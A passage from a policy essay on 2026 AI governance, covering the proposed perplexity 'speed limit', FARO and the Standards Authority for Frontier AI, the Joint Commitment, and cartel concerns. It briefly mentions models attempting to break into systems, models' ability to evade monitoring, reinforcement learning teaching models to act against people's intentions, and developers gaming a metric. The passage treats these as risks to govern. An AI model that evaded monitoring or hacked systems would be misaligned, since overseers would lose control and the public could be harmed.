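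The delay is strong evidence that formal standards can be too slow for AI. A developer can rewrite its safety framework several times while a committee is still working on its first draft. But that doesn't mean company rules could have replaced the standards. Frontier safety frameworks do little for someone rejected by a biased recruitment tool, and company principles on fairness are usually too vague to help.

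External rules can also be written faster than this. The EU's code of practice took less than a year to write, partly because its chairs did not need national standards bodies to agree. The Commission can write "common specifications" when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, although in February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead.

Some people involved in the work told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies might be delaying JTC 21 on purpose, because they would rather settle matters in ISO. Nobody has shown this, and complaints White reported from the 2026 summit suggest that some organisations want the standards soon. Still, postponing a law because its standards are late gives companies that dislike the law an incentive to delay the standards.

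### What companies supply from outside the committees

Companies also publish material that committees can draw on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, writes technical reports on how to implement safety frameworks. One report covers human uplift trials, in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with or without a model's help.

A committee could turn this into a requirement by specifying how many novices to recruit, how long to give them and what increase counts as dangerous. The report is useful because few people outside the companies have run such tests. But a standard based on this advice could be stricter than current industry practice, since the Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the flagship models it graded.

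The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation, set out practices in October 2026 that could later inform formal standards. The Institute works with several developers, so it can compare their methods, and it has no product to sell. But it depends on those developers for access to their models, and its practices are voluntary.

### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

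On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should compare their models by sharing each one's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform common safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not go past a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

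Perplexity can be worked out by hand for a short text such as "dogs chase cats". Before each word, the model gives a probability to every word that could come next. Suppose it gave "dogs" a probability of 1/2, "chase" 1/4 and "cats" 1/8. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sequence, 1/64. Perplexity is the inverse of that number, 64, reduced to an average per word by taking the cube root, because there are three words:

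(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

According to Stanciuc, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 in the figures OpenAI published, and the company's latest models score below 0.8. Perplexity cannot be less than 1, so these figures are its logarithm, which researchers call loss. Loss measures pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, but not the reinforcement learning that follows.

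Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on it.

The most important problem with limiting models by their loss is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to the speed limit idea. A limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

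OpenAI's figures support this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading closed models behaved the same way, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a limit could slow progress by about half at most.

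Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. In the example above, a developer could train its model to treat "cats" as a one-in-a-million word. The model's perplexity on the same sentence would jump from 4 to 200, even if it were still as good at mathematics or hacking. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the more extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might need to read the developer's training code and data to catch a subtler one.

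Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing companies would be difficult too, as Pachocki acknowledged. Models read text as tokens, and different models divide the same text differently. Suppose two models both give "dogs chase cats" a probability of 1/64, but one divides it into three tokens and the other into six. The first has a perplexity of 4 per token and the second 2, though they predicted the sentence equally well. Companies could probably fix this by using the same test text and measuring perplexity per character. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare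 a shared set of texts fairly easily.

They are more worried about what would happen when a limit ended, because companies would probably keep finding better training methods while it was in force and could then use them all at once. Even so, they think a limit on perplexity would be worth having if a reasonable third party judged whether companies complied. Pachocki's essay did not identify that third party.

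Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more closely related to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but they are harder to measure. For example, METR's estimates of research speed at Anthropic varied widely with the method.

The exchange took 12 days, far less time than a standards committee would need, and it produced data that only the two companies could have supplied. Outside researchers helped find the weaknesses in the proposal. But neither company can make the other accept its measure, and either could later drop one it had accepted. A committee such as SC 42 could standardise the test text and the unit of measurement, and the industry-run standards body proposed in 2026 might do so sooner. Setting a limit on how capable a model may become is a different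 kind of decision, because it depends on how much risk the public will accept.

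## Proposals of 2026 for an industry-run AI standards body

In 2026, several leading developers backed the idea of an industry-funded body that would write common safety standards and check whether companies follow them. Such a body could work faster than ISO or JTC 21, and no developer could rewrite its standards alone. Early versions put the body under federal supervision, but by late September three of the largest developers were planning one without it.

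### From a federal plan to a private one

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to frontier models before wider release. An earlier draft allowed a much longer review. By July, officials were negotiating voluntary standards on benchmarks, timing, and who could use new models in the US and abroad, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). The government has not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders can't check a release against it.

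On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the US, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power.

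The White House was soon considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes it as an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry. By early September the administration had two options, and the industry would run both, according to Constantin's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had reportedly called Trump about the proposed regulator.

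On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order had not won enough support inside the administration.

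The companies tentatively called the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). These details come from anonymous sources. As of early December, there was no public sign of a launch.

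Without federal supervision, the Authority would be much less like FINRA. It could copy FINRA's rulebook and committees, but brokers have to belong to FINRA, whereas a developer could leave the Authority and keep selling its models.

### How Google's proposed organisation would work

Google had published a more detailed plan in June, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO). Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. A federal agency, such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, would supervise FARO. FARO could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances.

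Every company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. "Frontier model" could at first mean any model trained with about 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure California uses. Google considers computing power a poor measure of risk, so it wants FARO or NIST to replace this test quickly with one based on dangerous abilities.

FARO would have no agreed safety standards to enforce when it opened, so Google would start with the companies' own frameworks:

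1. Each developer publishes a framework with risk thresholds, safeguards, security practices and plans for responding to incidents.
2. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer certifies to FARO that it has followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
3. Once a year, an outside audit firm checks whether the developer really did follow the framework.
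4. The developer can respond to the auditor's findings and plan corrections before the report becomes final.
5. The auditor sends the final report to FARO in confidence.

Suppose a developer skips a required test in March, mistakenly certifies that it followed its framework, and releases the model. An auditor notices in December, and the developer runs the test in January, before the report is final. By then, people have used the model for ten months without the promised test, and they may never find out.

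Google wants auditors to work from standard, predefined sets of documents, such as model cards, to protect trade secrets. An auditor limited to these documents might not notice something they leave out. METR's staff at Anthropic have a much better chance of discovering such an omission because they can talk to employees and use internal tools.

It makes sense to start with procedure because an auditor can establish whether a company ran a promised test without deciding how much risk is acceptable, and audit firms already do this kind of work. Certifying compliance before each release also creates a formal statement that a regulator or court could later use against the company. But outside audits of management systems made little measurable difference in the chemical industry. Google wants FARO to move on to substantive audits, which would check compliance with common safety standards, but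 gives no date.

It's also unclear how much of this would be compulsory. Google compares FARO to private bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members". But Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026) that FARO could verify "independent, voluntary audits". A developer that expects a bad result could decline a voluntary audit.

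Some of Google's examples don't support its case well. It cites the American Medical Association, but doctors don't have to join it, and state boards license them. It also cites the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. Congress created that board in 2002, after the accounting profession's self-regulation failed to prevent the Enron scandal.

Hassabis's plan, published 19 days after Walker's post, was stricter. Before a release, FARO would at first rely on the developer's assurances, whereas the body Hassabis proposed would test the model. That body would also check for deceptive abilities, while the benchmarks in Google's paper cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

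### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. The document gave no dates. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists the deadlines that the companies agreed with the White House's AI task force on 3 December.

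| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure they do not hack into systems | Publish a timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
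| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

Under the four layers, each company monitors its own models, hires its own auditor and reports to its own board. None of the layers lets one company check another, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

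The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. For example, if a company designs its monitoring to catch half of a model's attempts to break into other systems, monitoring that catches half is operating as intended. The companies and the government also haven't finished defining the key areas that the controls must cover, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news item based on American reporting.

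The White House has announced no way to enforce the commitment. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The auditors also have no stated deadline for finishing their work. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. Duball points out that Trump did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which could act against a company that lied about keeping its promises.

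Anthropic and OpenAI may already have met one deadline by bringing in METR and other assessors, since the commitment accepts either an auditor or an evaluator. Meta may have more to do, because its policy statement does not mention external audits. By January, outsiders should be able to see which companies have named an auditor, which makes this promise easier to check than most of the promises companies made to the White House in 2023. Outsiders may still learn little about what the auditors find.

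Zuckerberg called the commitment "a start", and the administration could still ask for more. Its task force adopted a charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February, to consider how the government should handle rapid progress in AI. It has commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

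Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) that it leaves other questions unanswered. He argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that any federal AI law should replace the states' differing rules with a single set. A voluntary commitment can't override state laws, so developers must still follow those in California, New York and Illinois.

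In early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the ten principles after King Charles III hosted talks in Scotland. Signatories promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. They are general, like the ethics principles that companies were publishing in 2018.

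### What five companies ask for

The companies that signed these documents disagree about who should have the final say over a dangerous model. Pielemeier and colleagues compared the policy statements of five developers. Microsoft has since published a new position, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026).

| Company | Who should oversee frontier AI | What should happen before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new government agency | The agency could test a model and block it if it posed a significant risk of catastrophe |
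| OpenAI | States at first, leading to a national standard; a stronger federal testing centre | The federal centre would test models; OpenAI does not address whether it could stop a release |
| Google | An industry-funded body under a federal agency | The developer certifies that it followed its own framework |
| Microsoft | Governments | Governments must test the models that define the frontier |
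| Meta | Companies working with the US government | No review before release; the government sees partly trained models instead |

Meta's offer would let officials see a model earlier than a review just before release would, but would not let them block the release. Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the US to lose its lead. Hassabis's 30-day review could cause a delay of about that length, or less if the developer ran some of its own final checks at the same time. If every American developer faced the same review, none would fall behind another because of it, so Zuckerberg's argument is mainly about competition with other countries.

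Microsoft says governments should build on practices companies have already developed, but keep authority over requirements and important decisions. This would let companies supply the content of external rules without deciding whether their own models comply. Microsoft also wants legal limits on AI that does AI research with little human control, and a tested way to shut down high-risk systems from outside.

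Anthropic's position is the hardest to determine. In its policy statement, it asks for an agency that can block models, but the draft bill that leaked in October would have made blocking one very difficult, and the company is also planning a standards body with no government oversight. Anthropic may be preparing for several political outcomes, but legislators can't easily tell which approach it would fight for.

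### Who should write the standards, and who should pay

Congress may not write AI rules soon, even if it would be the best body to do so. Gavoor argues that Congress is slow and divided, and that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for agencies to interpret and enforce the law. Gavoor therefore expects self-regulatory organisations to become a main way of governing AI in the US in the near term. The government could strengthen these organisations by tying its purchases to their benchmarks, and Congress could later turn their rules into law.

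The federal plan collapsed in September, which supports the first part of this prediction. But three states have passed laws on frontier AI, so a self-regulatory body would add to existing rules, at least for developers that operate in those states.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects to a federal regulator for a different reason. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he cites a Supreme Court decision in June that put every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under the president's control. A president could therefore dismiss an AI regulator who made an unwelcome decision. Gadinis thinks companies already have many of the necessary procedures, such as safety frameworks and internal reviews, but lack an independent standard and auditors to check whether they meet it.

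His model is international accounting. In 1973, the profession set up its own committee to write standards, and for 25 years it was, in his word, a "club". The Securities and Exchange Commission then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. From 2001, members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms, and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009, a group of public regulators gained a veto over who could join the board, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

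This history suggests that an industry body can become independent, but doing so took almost three decades and pressure from the SEC, a regulator that could open American markets to companies that used the standards. No public authority would have similar leverage over the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Accountants also had centuries of practice in measuring profit and debt, while researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's dangerous abilities.

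Gadinis also claims that the EU's AI Act copied the companies' own system "almost intact". This is an exaggeration. Companies had risk reviews before the Act, but they had not banned social scoring across the market or exposed themselves to fines of up to 7% of turnover.

In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that a body modelled on FINRA could work but worry about its design. Industry funding could create the same conflict of interest as in credit ratings, where bond issuers paid for the ratings, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would use only money from outside the industry to define what counts as "safe" and "tested".

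This arrangement would partly answer Hassabis's point about cost. A small number of experts can write a definition, but large tests require expensive computing power. A group that depends on the companies' equipment would still need a guarantee that the companies couldn't withdraw it after a bad result.

Evaluators could also have independent funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund them, so that safety claims no longer depend on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. The Gujarat trial supports this approach, since its auditors became more honest after a reform that included paying them from a common fund.

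A body that tests every frontier model would also become a target for spies, because a test might reveal a new way to attack a power grid. FINRA's inspections don't produce national secrets of this kind. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn against letting the intelligence agencies take over the body, and against keeping it so far from secret work that it fails to examine the most serious dangers.

Other critics want to rely more on law. After the companies signed the Joint Commitment, Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called for "robust legal liability" and regulation. Liability would apply to developers that never joined an industry body, and a court could award damages even if no standard covered the danger. But it would deter catastrophes less well than smaller harms. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, asked Congress in December for a separate AI regulator.

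An industry body may also ignore the harms that matter most to the public. Google would have FARO handle the national security risks of frontier models and leave everyday harms mainly to existing law. Gondwe criticises Google for this division in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, people will not trust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. David Beier and Mark MacCarthy want rules that give a voice to civil society and the people AI affects (*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, 2026). Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that companies need outside pressure to act in the public interest.

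### Would the body become a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of using safety to form a "cartel". He agrees that AI needs rules, but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere also has an interest in the outcome, because a strict common standard might force it to change more than its rivals. Its safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that SaferAI graded.

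Even a standard written in good faith could favour large companies. If testing and certification cost $20 million per model, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 10% for one with $200 million. Fees that rise with revenue would reduce the problem, but the smaller company would still have to hire people to prepare the evidence and wait for the result.

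Google's proposed test for membership would probably leave out most small developers at first, because training a model with 10²⁶ operations is expensive. A test based on models' abilities could include more of them later, as companies learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. Including them would be reasonable if their models were equally dangerous, but it would spread the cost to companies less able to pay.

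Developers that release their model weights face another difficulty. If a review misses a flaw in a closed model, the developer can restrict access or add a filter, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, and users can remove the safeguards. A careful reviewer might therefore hold open-weight models to a higher standard. This would partly reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also protect the companies planning the Authority, whose most capable models are all closed. An American standard would also do little to stop people from downloading an unreviewed Chinese model.

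Antitrust law exists partly to prevent this kind of abuse, even when competitors are only agreeing on technical standards. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against allowing plastic pipes. A plastics company sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the largest steel pipe maker was not immune from antitrust law, even though many governments routinely adopted the association's code as law.

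Three leading developers that wrote standards for everyone else would risk a similar lawsuit, particularly if they agreed to delay releases or refused to certify a competitor. The Authority could reduce this risk by opening its membership, publishing its reasons and allowing appeals. Gavoor also recommends limiting what competitors share with each other. Government supervision would help more if Congress provided for it by statute, because courts have sometimes exempted conduct that the SEC supervises under securities law from antitrust law.

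### The two plans and the six functions

The Authority and FARO are both incomplete, so some gaps in the table may be details their designers have not yet settled.

| Function | Standards Authority, as reported | Google's FARO |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a requirement | Standards for testing and incident reports; no published content | Companies' own frameworks first; common standards later, with no date |
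| Independent checking | Certified outside auditors; no details on who chooses or pays them | Outside firms check procedure each year; reports stay confidential |
| Consequences for breach | Not specified | Binding rules, but no stated penalties |
| Coverage of all relevant firms | Three companies are planning it; no known power over others | All frontier developers; no explanation of how to compel them |
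| Stability against unilateral change | Depends on voting rules that nobody has published | A federal agency could veto FARO's rules, but each company would still write its own framework |
| A say for those affected | None reported | Independent directors, but no stated number or process for public comment |

FARO looks stronger as proposed, mainly because a federal agency would supervise it. But its early audits would test companies against frameworks that the companies could still rewrite. The Authority might introduce common standards sooner, since it wouldn't have to wait for the government, though its founders could also abandon it quickly.

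The Authority could gain some power without a new law if customers required its certificate. If the Pentagon, insurers and the big cloud platforms all did, a developer that lost its certificate would lose a lot of business, which could provide the penalty missing from the earlier example of five firms. Refusing to certify a competitor would also do far more damage, and so be more likely to lead to an antitrust case. Google sells both cloud services and AI models, so it could end up helping to write the standard, seeking certification for its own models, and deciding whether to sell a rival's uncertified model to its customers.
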